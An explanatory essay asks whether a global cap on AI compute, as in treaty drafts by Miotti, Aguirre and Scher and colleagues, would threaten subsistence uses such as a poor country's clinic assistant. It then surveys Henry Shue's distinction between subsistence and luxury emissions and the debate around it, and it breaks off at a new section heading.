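# Subsistence and luxury uses of compute under a global cap on AI

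## What would a global AI cap restrict, and what would it leave alone?

A global AI cap is an international limit on the computing used for artificial intelligence. It could limit the size of the training runs that produce new models, the number of specialised chips anyone may hold, how fast a system may run, or the research that makes systems more capable. No binding cap seems to exist as of December 2026, but since 2023 several authors have drafted one in some detail, mostly because they fear that AI companies will build a system nobody can control.

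The drafts target a small number of enormous projects, nearly all in rich countries, but the same chips also do more ordinary work. In 1993 the philosopher Henry Shue argued that a climate treaty must not ask poor people to give up necessities so that rich people can keep luxuries. One could raise the same worry about a cap on AI and ask whether it should include a protected floor, meaning an amount of computing power or AI service that the cap may not take away, or must even guarantee. Nobody seems to have applied Shue's distinction to computing power in print, and whether the worry arises at all depends on what a cap restricts.

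A health ministry in a low-income country might run an AI assistant for its rural clinics. A nurse types a patient's symptoms into a phone, and a language model gives the relevant part of the national treatment guidelines in a language that nurse and patient both speak. If a global cap came into force, would the assistant still be able to run? The same question applies to a school that uses a model as a tutor, though its conversations are longer and more people use it at once.

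What a cap would restrict depends partly on where the model runs. The ministry may own a couple of servers, rent chips in someone else's data centre, or pay a foreign company for the service without dealing with chips at all. Individuals and small businesses mostly use AI in this last way today, according to *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital technology.

### The computing behind a clinic assistant

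Compute means the processing power that people use to build or run AI systems, or the chips that supply it. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. They measure the size of a job in FLOP and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second, much as they would measure water in litres and its flow in litres per minute. The difference matters because some proposals cap the total and others cap the rate.

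AI developers do this arithmetic on specialised chips. The usual standard for comparing them is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) rates the H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. An H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips with that much processing power.

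A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets or changes them. A program feeds the model text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, such as the ministry's own guidelines and some dialogues in the local language. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, which doesn't change the weights. One answer takes almost no compute compared with a training run, but inference continues for as long as people keep asking, and the World Bank expects that it could eventually need more compute than training.

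Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. A ministry with its own servers would almost certainly run one of these open-weight models.

Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s, working at half their peak, need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, a thousand H100s would reach 10²⁴ in about twelve days, while a ministry that fine-tunes its assistant for one day on eight H100s uses roughly 7 × 10²⁰. The last two figures are calculated from theirs, and they show how much less compute a clinic uses than a frontier laboratory.

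### Three drafts and their numbers

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is an early treaty text. Miotti wrote it while working at the AI company Conjecture and borrowed part of its form from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In 2025 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed caps on both training and inference in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) The fullest text is by Scher and colleagues of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation known for arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Their appendix has fifteen articles, nearly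 all with commentary, and they ask readers to treat its numbers as best guesses.

| | Miotti | Keep the Future Human | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for further training of existing models |
| Oversight starts at | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 10²² FLOP |
| Chips | States report large concentrations | No limit on holdings | No more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities |
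| Inference | No limit on rate | 10²⁰ FLOP per second for each system | No limit on rate |
| Research | No separate limit | No separate limit | Bans or controls on work that advances general AI |

The two treaty texts set the limit at 10²⁴ operations. Miotti counts 32-bit operations and Scher and colleagues start from 16-bit ones, so the limits are less alike than they look. Aguirre's limit is a thousand times higher. He set it above every model that existed when he wrote because he wants a backstop against a runaway to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set theirs slightly below the state of the art of August 2025, partly as a buffer against better algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations each year. Aguirre's cap would therefore leave all the AI of 2025 as it was, while Scher and colleagues' cap would ban rebuilding some of it.

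### Limits on training

A ban on large training runs does not stop anyone from running a model that already exists. The ministry's assistant and the school's tutor would work exactly as they did before the ban. This simple case fully describes Aguirre's cap.

Miotti's text is different. His abstract describes a ban on development, but Article II obliges states to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the line, with no exception for models already released. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models were above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Two of them are DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴, both open-weight models that a ministry might download. Read literally, the article would require the ministry to delete its assistant. The wording covers clinics, though it seems unlikely that Miotti had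 them in mind.

Smaller models would also face restrictions. Any entity that *uses* a system trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that it follows appropriate safeguards. Miotti's examples include outside audits and probabilistic risk assessments. Sixteen H100s can do 10²¹ FLOP in less than a day, so almost any language model good enough for a clinic would fall in this range. A large company has staff to handle the compliance work, but a ministry with four engineers may not. Article VII commits the parties to collaborate on spreading the benefits of safe AI globally, but it doesn't specify how much they must do or who is responsible.

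Because nobody can recall released weights, Scher and colleagues let people go on using existing models and restrict only large modifications, which they limit to 10²³ FLOP. The ministry's day of fine-tuning uses less than a hundredth of that. It is also far below 10²² FLOP, where oversight begins, so the ministry needs no permission. Reaching the limit would take sixteen H100s about 73 days.

It would be harder for the ministry, or a group of neighbouring countries, to train a new model for languages that the big companies neglect. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The developer must first hand over the training code and give staff of the treaty's technical body supervised access to all the training data. That is a demanding requirement for medical records, even with the draft's safeguards against copying.

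Medicine has a possible way around this. Under Article IV, the technical body may authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general deems safe. A carve-out can bring a presumption of approval or permission to exceed 10²⁴. But carve-outs are discretionary, the United States and China can each veto them, and a health ministry has no enforceable right to one. Education is not on the list, so a school system that wanted to train its own AI tutor would have to qualify under "other activities".

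### Limits on chips

Chip limits would apply even to the ministry's own server room. Scher and colleagues allow up to sixteen H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities, which are data centres whose operators declare their chips to inspectors. Two servers with eight H100s each would meet this limit exactly. Adding a third in the same building would create a "covered chip cluster", which the government would have to house in a declared facility within 120 days.

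Owners keep their chips, but a small cluster would probably be moved to a larger data centre, and its owner would then use it remotely. Scher and colleagues do not find this too onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. That is reasonable for a firm in Frankfurt, but a ministry elsewhere may have bought its own servers because its connection to the outside world keeps failing. If the country has no large data centre, the nearest suitable one may also be across a border.

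The rule in Article VII about failed verification is more serious. If the technical body decides that current methods cannot give enough assurance that some hardware is free of prohibited work, the operators must switch it off. The article makes no exception for hardware that serves a hospital. Such cases would not be rare at first because, according to the commentary, chips are expected to need either continuous on-site inspection or a shutdown until remote monitoring matures. Inspectors will presumably go first to the giant data centres, which could do the most harm. A small cluster in a poor country could then be shut down because no inspector was available, even if nobody suspected the ministry running it of prohibited work.

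Under Article VI, sales of new chips carry a presumption of approval if the buyer is a party to the treaty and a presumption of denial otherwise. The treaty's Executive Council may also limit how many AI chips the world produces in a year, at a level that allows "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". This is meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty. It also favours countries that already have chips, an effect the commentary does not discuss. A country with a million ageing chips can replace them all, while a country with none must hope for a share of the modest expansion.

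The Council decides on that share, and at first its only members are the United States and China. Other parties may recommend amendments to the agreement, but the Council need not adopt them.

Scher and colleagues treat security, access to AI infrastructure for allowed uses, and the right to own chips under supervision as inducements for smaller countries to sign. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a floor, which is owed to patients whatever their government does, because an inducement works only if the people of a country that stays out can lose something. The draft would let non-members rent monitored chips abroad. According to the commentary, however, restrictions could go further and cut non-members off from rented chips and from the online interfaces through which companies sell access to their models. A ministry could then lose its AI assistant because its government refused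 to sign, even if the ministry had never owned a chip.

### Limits on inference and on research

Aguirre's cap on inference would not restrict a clinic, even though inference is nearly all that a clinic does. By his own rough conversion, 10¹⁸ FLOP per second corresponds to about a thousand H100s, so his cap of 10²⁰ is around 100,000 H100s working as one system. The ministry's sixteen chips are about one six-thousandth of that. The cap also applies to each AI system separately, so heavy use by a company in California would not reduce what a clinic elsewhere could use.

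If a cap instead limited the total inference of a country or the world, answers to nurses would draw on the same allowance as advertising slogans. Shue had roughly this situation in mind with emissions. None of the drafts contains such a cap. Scher and colleagues come closest, with a provision that inspectors may restrict the speed of chips, or of the links between them, to make permitted inference easier to tell from forbidden training. Slower links would do little harm to inference, which needs much less bandwidth than training. Slower chips would make inference slower or more expensive.

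Scher and colleagues' reason for otherwise leaving inference alone may not last. As of August 2025, they wrote, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If that changed, governments would have to control inference as well as training. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly able to build its own next generation, according to *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia*, an opinion column in the Italian newspaper il Giornale. Amodei's view is that of a company head, and the column reports it secondhand. Still, anyone who believes him has a reason to cap inference that Scher and colleagues did not have, and the lower that cap is, the closer it comes to restricting ordinary services.

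Aguirre points out that his own scheme would become stricter over time, because a fixed limit catches smaller and smaller clusters as hardware improves, and eventually perhaps single chips. One tool he describes is a licence that meters inference. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, permits a certain amount of computation, and the model stops when the permission lapses. He has large clusters in mind, but if the same device were used in a clinic, a foreign supplier could shut down the clinic's model.

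Limits on research would not affect the assistant at first. Scher and colleagues allow and even encourage research on specific applications such as medical diagnostics, so the ministry's engineers could keep improving a tool that reads X-rays. The draft restricts work that makes general models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better chips and chip manufacturing. The commentary extends the ban to inference algorithms. The ministry therefore keeps its assistant, but the price of an answer largely stops falling. A rich country can afford the prices from the year the treaty took effect, but for a country that was waiting until it could afford the service, a freeze on efficiency works a bit like a tax. This would affect schools more than clinics, because a tutor is a general-purpose conversational model, and the restriction targets improvements to those models.

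### Who has the compute now

All these effects depend on where the chips are, and data on this are poor. The World Bank calls its findings "just indicative" because companies and governments don't disclose the details of their AI hardware. It had to use stand-ins such as supercomputers, data centres that rent space to many customers, and sales of cloud services. None of these is a direct count of AI chips, and a list of supercomputers probably misses much of what the big technology companies own.

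Computing capacity is so concentrated in high-income countries that the pattern would hold even if the figures contained substantial errors. As of June 2025, high-income countries hosted 86 percent of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers and 97 percent of their capacity. Middle-income countries other than China and India had 1 percent of that capacity, though they are home to 48 percent of the world's people and produce 15 percent of its output. High-income countries had 77 percent of the capacity in shared data centres, measured by electrical power, while upper-middle-income countries had 18 percent, lower-middle-income countries 5 percent and low-income countries less than 0.1 percent.

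On the whole, poorer countries do not make up the difference by renting computing power. The World Bank estimates that the United States provides 87 percent of the world's cloud computing exports. In 2023, high-income countries bought 84 percent of those American exports, lower-middle-income countries bought 2 percent, and low-income countries bought a share that rounds to zero.

Middle-income countries hold few chips but use a lot of AI, because they can reach models abroad over the internet. They generated more than 40 percent of ChatGPT traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Traffic counts visits, so the figure doesn't show how much of this use was essential. Even so, a cap on chips in Virginia can cut off an assistant in Hanoi. A ministry that relies on a foreign AI service is affected by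 whatever rules bind its supplier, and it may have had no part in writing them.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Very little has been agreed so far, and nothing that limits compute. The accord that leading American AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. There were many calls for restraint that month. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. After speeches by world leaders at the United Nations, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, and asked for practical solutions to follow. Capacity-building means helping poorer countries develop their own abilities, so the debate included both halves of the floor question, slowing those ahead and equipping the rest.

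The American position has since hardened, or at least has not softened much. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is VOA's label for AI in general.) The American treasury secretary said afterwards that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that rely on AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this. il Giornale adds that Trump then expressed openness to "common guardrails" with China, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one sentence in an opinion column.

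The United Nations has spent more than a decade on a much narrower subject, weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In November countries agreed to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Those talks did not cover compute, but if states cannot agree on limits for such weapons in that time, a treaty that counts every large cluster of chips on earth is not close. Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, a podcast interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, attributes part of the difficulty to a split between developed and developing countries over which risks of AI matter.

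AI companies have also proposed limits. Amodei wants an understanding with China, modeled on the SALT treaties that limited Soviet and American missiles, with a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with progress measured mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Limits of this kind apply to what a model can do, regardless of how many operations went into it. Scher and colleagues would have preferred that approach but gave it up because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A clinic running a model from 2025 would be well below any limit OpenAI is likely to suggest.

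### Where the question of a floor arises

A cap can hurt the ministry by taking away a service it has or by closing off one it hoped to get. Limits on training mostly do neither. Where they do, as with Miotti's ban on use, an exemption for models that are already public, like the one Scher and colleagues include, keeps the clinic's assistant running without a floor. Limits on inference leave clinics alone as long as they apply only to single, very large systems. Limits set per country, or set low, would immediately raise the question of whether clinics need a floor.

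Limits on chips can affect subsistence uses in two ways, through shutdowns and through production quotas. Limits on training are hard to separate from limits on chips in practice, because inspectors cannot see a training run from outside. They have to know where the chips are and what the chips are doing. As a result, a treaty meant mainly to stop runs above 10²⁴ FLOP also includes rules about a ministry's third server. A government can support a training cap without intending to restrict any clinic's computing and still find that enforcement restricts it.

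Low-income countries have less than a thousandth of the world's shared data-centre capacity today, with no treaty in force, so a sceptic may ask why a treaty about superintelligence should have to fix that. This objection has some force against the demand that a cap *guarantee* compute to countries that have never had it. It has much less force if the cap is a production quota. Without a quota, a poor country's shortage may ease as chips get cheaper and more plentiful, but under one, a council decides how many chips are made and so becomes partly responsible for the shortage.

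## What did Henry Shue mean by subsistence and luxury emissions?

Shue's distinction came out of an argument about how to design a treaty. In 1992, at the United Nations Conference on Environment and Development in Rio de Janeiro, governments signed a framework convention on climate change that left binding limits on greenhouse gases to later agreements. The first negotiations had concentrated on carbon dioxide from burning fuel, but one proposal was for a comprehensive treaty covering every greenhouse gas. In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions*, Shue (1993) asked whether such a treaty was the best next step.

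Shue listed four questions of justice that a comprehensive climate treaty raises. The first two are who should pay to prevent the warming that can still be avoided and who should pay to cope with the rest. The third is what distribution of wealth would let rich and poor countries bargain fairly about those costs. The fourth is how much each country may emit, both in the long run and during the transition. The treaty's supporters mostly addressed a different question, how to cut emissions for the least money.

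### Cutting whatever is cheapest to cut

Greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from Lagos or Los Angeles. Methane is stronger, molecule for molecule, and disappears sooner, but economists can still express it as an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. When all gases are measured in the same unit, the obvious policy is to cut emissions wherever cutting a tonne costs least. *Practical Climate Change Policy*, in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, argues for such a system. All participating countries would be under a cap, and those that found cuts expensive at home could pay for cheaper ones elsewhere, mainly in developing countries, to everybody's benefit.

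Many of the emissions that are cheap to cut come from poor people. Flooded rice fields and cattle give off methane. *Debating Greenhouse Gas Emission Responsibilities* names herders, rice growers and people who clear forest for small fields as the rural poor whose emissions are in dispute.

Suppose, with invented prices, that a family grows $200 worth of rice a year on a field whose methane warms the planet as much as two tonnes of carbon dioxide. Paying the family to give up the crop would cost $100 a tonne. A commuter in a rich country emits two tonnes more than he needs to by driving a large car, and he would want $1,200, or $600 a tonne, to switch to a smaller one. For that $1,200, a climate fund could pay six families to stop growing rice and cut emissions by six times as much, so an economist who looked only at cost per tonne would have to recommend paying the families.

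Prices like these depend on wealth as well as need. The commuter's is high partly because he has money, and the family's is low because it has so little. Shue objected that the cheapest-first rule ignores a difference in kind between emissions that meet vital, often pressing needs and emissions that are "inessential or even frivolous". He wanted emissions that people need for survival or decency to have strong priority, however cheap they are to eliminate.

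Defenders of the rule can reply that the family gets its $200, and that it is no worse off if it sells freely at a price that covers the crop. This is a good reply if the payment is full and reliable and the family can buy food nearby. It is weaker if the payments stop after three years, or if so many families accept that rice becomes expensive. It fails if the family has to buy permits. In a cap-and-trade system, a government sets total emissions, issues permits for that amount and lets people trade them. A family with too few permits must bid for more against the commuter, who will outbid it.

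Shue (2019) writes in *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* that he devised the distinction to prevent this last danger, in which market schemes such as cap-and-trade price people out of energy when they can afford only fossil fuels. In *Human Rights Versus Emissions Rights*, Tim Hayward (2007), a political theorist at Edinburgh, gives a narrower origin. He says Shue coined "subsistence emissions" for the methane from cattle in subsistence economies, and that the term suits carbon dioxide less well. The difference matters because a household can switch from kerosene to solar power more easily than a herder can stop cows from producing methane.

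Shue proposed keeping some emissions out of the market. *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (Gardiner 2004), a survey of the field, describes his proposal as an inalienable right to the minimum emissions necessary for survival or for some minimal quality of life. People cannot sell or sign away an inalienable right, so a desperate family could not trade next year's cooking fuel for this month's rent. Emissions above the minimum could still be traded, and Shue did not insist that they be shared equally.

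### Basic rights and the duties they create

Shue had already explained why necessities come first in his 1980 book on American foreign policy, *Basic Rights*. He called a right basic if nobody can enjoy any other right without it, and he described basic rights as marking "the line beneath which no one is to be allowed to sink". A starving woman cannot make much use of her right to vote, and anyone who controls her food can make her give that right up. Shue therefore counted subsistence as a basic right, alongside physical security. He defined subsistence roughly as clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and some preventive health care.

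Each of these rights creates three duties: not to deprive people of what they have a right to, to protect them from others who would deprive them, and to aid those who are already deprived. Shue argued that a right to food and a right against assault both need all three duties. Many philosophers had thought the two rights differed in kind, because somebody has to provide food, while an attacker need only stay away. But a right against assault gives little protection without police and courts, which cost money, and people can often honour a farmer's right to food just by leaving her land alone.

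In one of the book's examples, a landowner in a poor village grows black beans, which the villagers eat, until he signs a contract to grow flowers for export. Flowers take fewer workers, so some villagers lose their jobs just as beans become more expensive, and their children end up malnourished. The landowner and the exporter made an ordinary lawful contract and meant no harm. Shue concludes that a duty not to deprive isn't enough, because somebody must also set rules that prevent ordinary contracts from having such results.

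The rice family could suffer in much the same way if a climate fund bought up fields across its district. A treaty that forced the family to stop planting would breach the duty not to deprive. Governments would owe the family protection from buyers who could outbid it, because only governments can write the rules of an emissions market. If the family already had too little energy to cook or keep warm, a ban on taking its permits would not help, and the family would have a claim to aid.

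In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), Shue shows that an equal rate of contribution can look fair, even generous to the poorest, and still leave them with too little to survive on. In his example, three parties have 90, 30 and 9 units, each worth $100 of yearly income, and each must contribute a third to a common project. The richest pays $3,000 and the poorest only $300. This leaves the richest with $6,000 and the middle party with $2,000, but the poorest, who needs $750 to survive, drops from $900 to $600.

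### Shares of a fixed total

All this protects poor people from the costs of cutting emissions. In *After You*, Shue (1994) went further and argued that rich countries were already wrong to emit as much as they did, with or without a treaty.

Shue's argument starts from the atmosphere's limited capacity to absorb greenhouse gases without warming. Nobody can add much to this capacity, though people used to think it was unlimited. If it is fixed, whatever one country uses is unavailable to others, and a country that takes more than its fair share makes others worse off unfairly. Shue calls this harming them. Most people think it is worse to go on harming someone than to refuse to help, so the duty to stop is a strong one. The rich country should cut its excess at its own expense and may not use the cuts as a bargaining chip.

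Suppose the world's total emissions only have to stop growing, which is a mild assumption about the science. People in poverty must emit more to escape it, at least while they depend on fossil fuels, so rich people must cut their emissions by at least as much as the poor add.

Shue declined to say exactly where a fair share ends. He compared the question to a ball game, in which a ball near the line is hard to call but one among the spectators is plainly out. He cited figures from the economist Thomas Drennen showing that industrialised countries had 15.7 percent of the world's people and 48.5 percent of its carbon emissions, while developing countries other than China had 51.9 percent of the people and 14.9 percent of the emissions. Annual emissions per person were 11.9 tons of carbon dioxide in industrialised countries and 1.1 tons in developing countries. Those figures are more than thirty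 years old, and comparing countries hides differences among the people within them. Wallace and Welton (2024), in *Taxing Luxury Emissions*, compare people instead and cite studies in which the top tenth of emitters produce half of all emissions and the bottom half produce a tenth.

### Which emissions count

Shue could leave the line between subsistence and luxury emissions vague as long as the cases he discussed were clear, but later writers wanted a definition. The political theorist Göran Duus-Otterström defines a subsistence emission as one that satisfies a vital interest when, at the time of emitting, there is no reasonable way to satisfy that interest with fewer emissions.

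Satisfying an interest, in this sense, means reaching an adequate level of it. Food is a vital interest, but the emissions from producing food for overeating don't qualify, because the eater is already adequately nourished. The condition about alternatives excludes more emissions. People have an interest in heat, light and transport, not in emitting as such, so if they could get these cleanly, no emissions from energy would count as subsistence emissions. The word "reasonable" softens this condition a little. Someone in a remote area could conceivably do everything by bicycle, but that may be too much to expect, in which case some of her driving emissions count as subsistence emissions.

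One of Duus-Otterström's four clarifications corrects Shue's vocabulary. He finds "luxury" too crude a name for all emissions that aren't for subsistence. A parent who fetches a child from school in an SUV when there is a bus does not need those emissions, but the trip is less frivolous than a joyride in the same car. He prefers the term "non-subsistence emissions", which can be more or less frivolous. People still use "luxury" in public debate, usually for extreme cases. Wallace and Welton, for example, use it for the carbon-intensive lives of the rich, with their private jets and yachts.

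Needs also vary with infrastructure. A car is rarely necessary in a city with good trams, but it may be the only way to get to work in a suburb without buses. People in both places have the same interest in moving around, but meeting it produces more emissions in the suburb. The awkward result is that a country built around the car can claim larger subsistence emissions than one that wasn't.

Emissions can also count as subsistence emissions when better decisions in the past could have prevented the need for them. If a government spent decades subsidising coal, a household with a coal stove still needs its stove this winter. The history affects who is to blame and who should pay for the change, but not what the household needs now.

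Rich people have subsistence emissions too. Almost nobody can currently eat, keep warm and get to work without emitting something, so some of a banker's emissions are for subsistence. Some writers instead define subsistence emissions as whatever people at or below subsistence level emit. Duus-Otterström rejects this because poor people sometimes emit for inessential reasons. On that definition, a poor household that had free and plentiful solar power but chose to burn coal would still be producing subsistence emissions, which he finds absurd.

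### Survival or a decent life

The distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions depends on which interests are vital. On a survival-based view, vital interests cover a life of normal length without serious physical impairment. On a decency-based view, they cover what makes a life minimally good, including some social life as well as food and shelter. Shue's phrase "survival or decency" is compatible with either view.

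Dominic Roser and Christian Seidel illustrate the problem with two journeys. A very poor person's bus ride to look for work clearly produces subsistence emissions, but an intercontinental flight to a brother's wedding is harder to classify. The flight plainly doesn't count as subsistence on the survival view, but it does on the decency view if attending central family events is part of a minimally good life. Roser and Seidel conclude that the boundary between subsistence and luxury is blurred. Duus-Otterström replies that the definition is precise enough and that the uncertainty is about how much a brother's wedding matters. He is probably right about where the uncertainty lies, but an official would still have to decide how to classify the flight.

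Gardiner has a sharper worry about letting societies decide which of their emissions are necessary. Martino Traxler, who largely accepts Shue's argument, counts as necessary whatever a society "needs or finds indispensable in order to survive". Gardiner recalls the first President Bush's remark that the American way of life was not up for negotiation. If a society's habits can make its emissions necessary, climate policy cannot question those habits, though several writers think the real challenge of climate change is to ask how people should live. The survival view avoids this problem but protects very little, since a treaty could satisfy it and still keep a country poor.

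### Permission without exemption

Several writers have thought that if people may emit what they need, they owe nothing for the damage. Narasimha Rao and Paul Baer treat subsistence emissions as a threshold for exemption from the burdens of climate policy, and Daniel Burkett holds that people have no moral responsibility for them. Duus-Otterström thinks these writers confuse being permitted to do something with being exempt from its costs.

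He uses a case by the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A hiker caught in a life-threatening mountain blizzard finds a locked cabin, breaks a window, and stays for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought she was justified, but he also thought, as nearly everyone does, that she owed the owner for the window, the food and the furniture.

Duus-Otterström calls her permission qualified. She would have had it even if she had known she would never pay, but failing to pay would then be a separate wrong. If she were too poor to compensate the owner at all, her permission would be unqualified and she would owe nothing. For emissions, the test is whether someone can make up for the harm without giving up their own vital interests. A well-off commuter in a suburb without buses may drive to work but owes something for it, while the rice family probably owes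 nothing.

How many people would owe something for their subsistence emissions depends on where one sets the income line. *Greenhouse Development Rights*, a framework for dividing the costs of climate policy, sets it at $7,500 a year. Duus-Otterström estimates that roughly a fifth of the world's population would owe something at that level.

They could pay to remove or prevent an equal amount of gas elsewhere, help others adapt to a warmer climate, or compensate people who have suffered losses. None of these works very well. Sellers of offsets have taken money to protect forests that nobody planned to cut down, and a newly planted tree takes years to absorb the carbon and may burn. Duus-Otterström accepts that such remedies are partial, and he uses this to answer the further objection that anyone could then buy the right to a yacht. Because payment repairs only part of the damage, it is better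 not to emit, and people can reasonably give up yachts but not heating.

### Does anyone have a right to emit?

Hayward objects more fundamentally to the idea of a right to emissions. He argues that people have good claims to a human right to an adequate environment, and that it would be a mistake to recognise a human right to pollute beside it. In his view, the worst off have a right to secure access to the means of a decent life. He would work out both matters in terms of "ecological space", a person's share of natural resources and of what the environment can absorb, including carbon.

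Shue has conceded part of this. In an October 2017 talk reported by PTRG (2017), a political theory group at Edinburgh, he said that the inalienable human right is to subsistence, not to subsistence emissions themselves. But in special circumstances, a society may be able to provide subsistence only by emitting carbon. He thinks institutions should then give poor people a legal right to the necessary emissions.

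The two views differ little in practice where no alternative to the fossil fuel exists. If a family can cook only with kerosene, its right to a decent life means little unless it may burn kerosene. The views would differ more if clean alternatives were available but expensive. A right to emit would entitle the family to go on burning kerosene, perhaps for decades, with fumes in the kitchen and no electricity, while a right to the means of a decent life would entitle it to a better stove and some electricity. Hayward has the stronger case here, and Shue comes close to accepting it in his reformulation.

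### When necessities alone fill the budget

Gardiner points out that Shue's principle constrains total emissions as well as how they are shared. If some emissions are morally essential, governments may have to guarantee them even when the total exceeds what scientists recommend. Traxler defends this by comparing subsistence emissions to self-defence. People who must choose between suffering harm today and harming others in the future have an excuse for the future harm, though they should keep it small and may owe compensation. The comparison is imperfect because future flood victims, unlike attackers, have done nothing to lose their protection. They also have vital interests, and Duus-Otterström accepts that these may sometimes override the permission to emit.

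Caney (2012) explains in *Just Emissions* that whether the necessities exceed the budget depends on how high one sets the minimum, how far people need fossil fuels to reach it, and how much the world may still emit. He cites an estimate that humanity could emit slightly under half a trillion more tonnes of carbon, or about 1.8 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and keep an even chance of staying below two degrees of warming. As an illustration, eight billion people each emitting 1.1 tonnes a year, the average for developing countries in Shue's figures, would take two centuries to use up that budget. At four tonnes each, they would take less than sixty years.

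The lower figure includes people in extreme poverty, so it doesn't show what a decent life requires, and the world has used up a good part of that budget since 2012. The emissions needed for survival will probably still fit within the budget for a long time, but those needed for a generous standard of decency may not, unless clean energy arrives first. In its preface to *Greenhouse Development Rights*, the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2008) already warned that the budget was so tight that it was too late to talk only of cuts in industrialised countries.

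Duus-Otterström thinks his point about the cabin makes this conflict less severe, because people who can pay for their subsistence emissions must do so. That does reduce the conflict, but mainly by making some emitters pay for the damage. Paying for sea walls doesn't remove carbon from the air, and only offsets that work would bring emissions back within the budget.

Gardiner also doubts that a guaranteed minimum differs much from an equal share for everyone, because people who had to agree on a minimum would be tempted to set it so high that nothing remained to divide. Hayward, too, doubts that securing enough for everybody would leave any surplus. Caney replies that even if the minimums used up the whole budget, the shares would be unequal because people's needs differ. Some live in colder places, depend on electrical medical equipment or have a disability that makes transport more necessary.

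Gardiner also sees a political danger in defining "essential" too broadly or too narrowly. Some people will claim that nearly everything they do is essential. Rich countries may instead set the essential minimum very low and divide the rest according to existing use, which would leave poor countries with just enough to survive and no room to develop. The decency view is partly a protection against this, since it makes a very low minimum harder to defend.

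### After clean energy became affordable

In 1994 Shue had already written that poor people could become richer without emitting more if rich countries paid to develop carbon-free energy. He set the idea aside because, he wrote, politicians did not take it seriously. By 2019 the idea had become realistic because carbon-free energy could be as affordable and accessible as fossil fuel, so he revised his position.

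The main change was that in the 2017 talk, which presented the paper he published in 2019, Shue said the world must eliminate fossil-fuel emissions very soon, including the subsistence emissions that his 1993 article seemed to protect for the long run. He thought poor people need energy and should get it without carbon, with help from richer countries if they cannot afford the switch. He also thought that governments using markets to cut emissions in the meantime must still protect the energy needs of the poor. The change follows from Duus-Otterström's condition about alternatives, because once a household can reasonably get solar power, the emissions from its kerosene no longer count as subsistence emissions.

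*Justifying subsistence emissions, past and present* (2019), a commentary on Shue's paper, examines whether the distinction can still justify shielding poor people from the costs of climate policy. Shue thinks the distinction remains useful for judging what governments promise. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target, and nobody can enforce it. Deciding whether a target is fair requires a view of how much the country may emit and for what. The Climate Equity Reference Framework, which Shue considers the best-justified method for such assessments, depends on distinguishing necessities from luxuries.

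Hayward (2019), in *Meeting Human Need Under Ecological Constraints*, warns against too much faith in falling prices, because a low price may not reflect a technology's effects on land and livelihoods or its damage to other parts of nature. He refers to the Indian environmentalist Sunita Narain, whose work with Anil Agarwal helped inspire Shue's distinction. In her account, poor communities in India lose their livelihoods both to ordinary industrial projects and to projects that change land use to meet climate agreements.

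Shue shares the worry about land, which is his other reason for keeping subsistence in view even if subsistence emissions disappear. Many plans for limiting warming rely on growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon. By the estimate he gives, this could take an area one to two times the size of India. It would also need a great deal of water, which farmers need to grow food. He asks whose land and water would be used, and through what political process anyone would gain control of them.

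## Can anyone need compute in the way people need energy?

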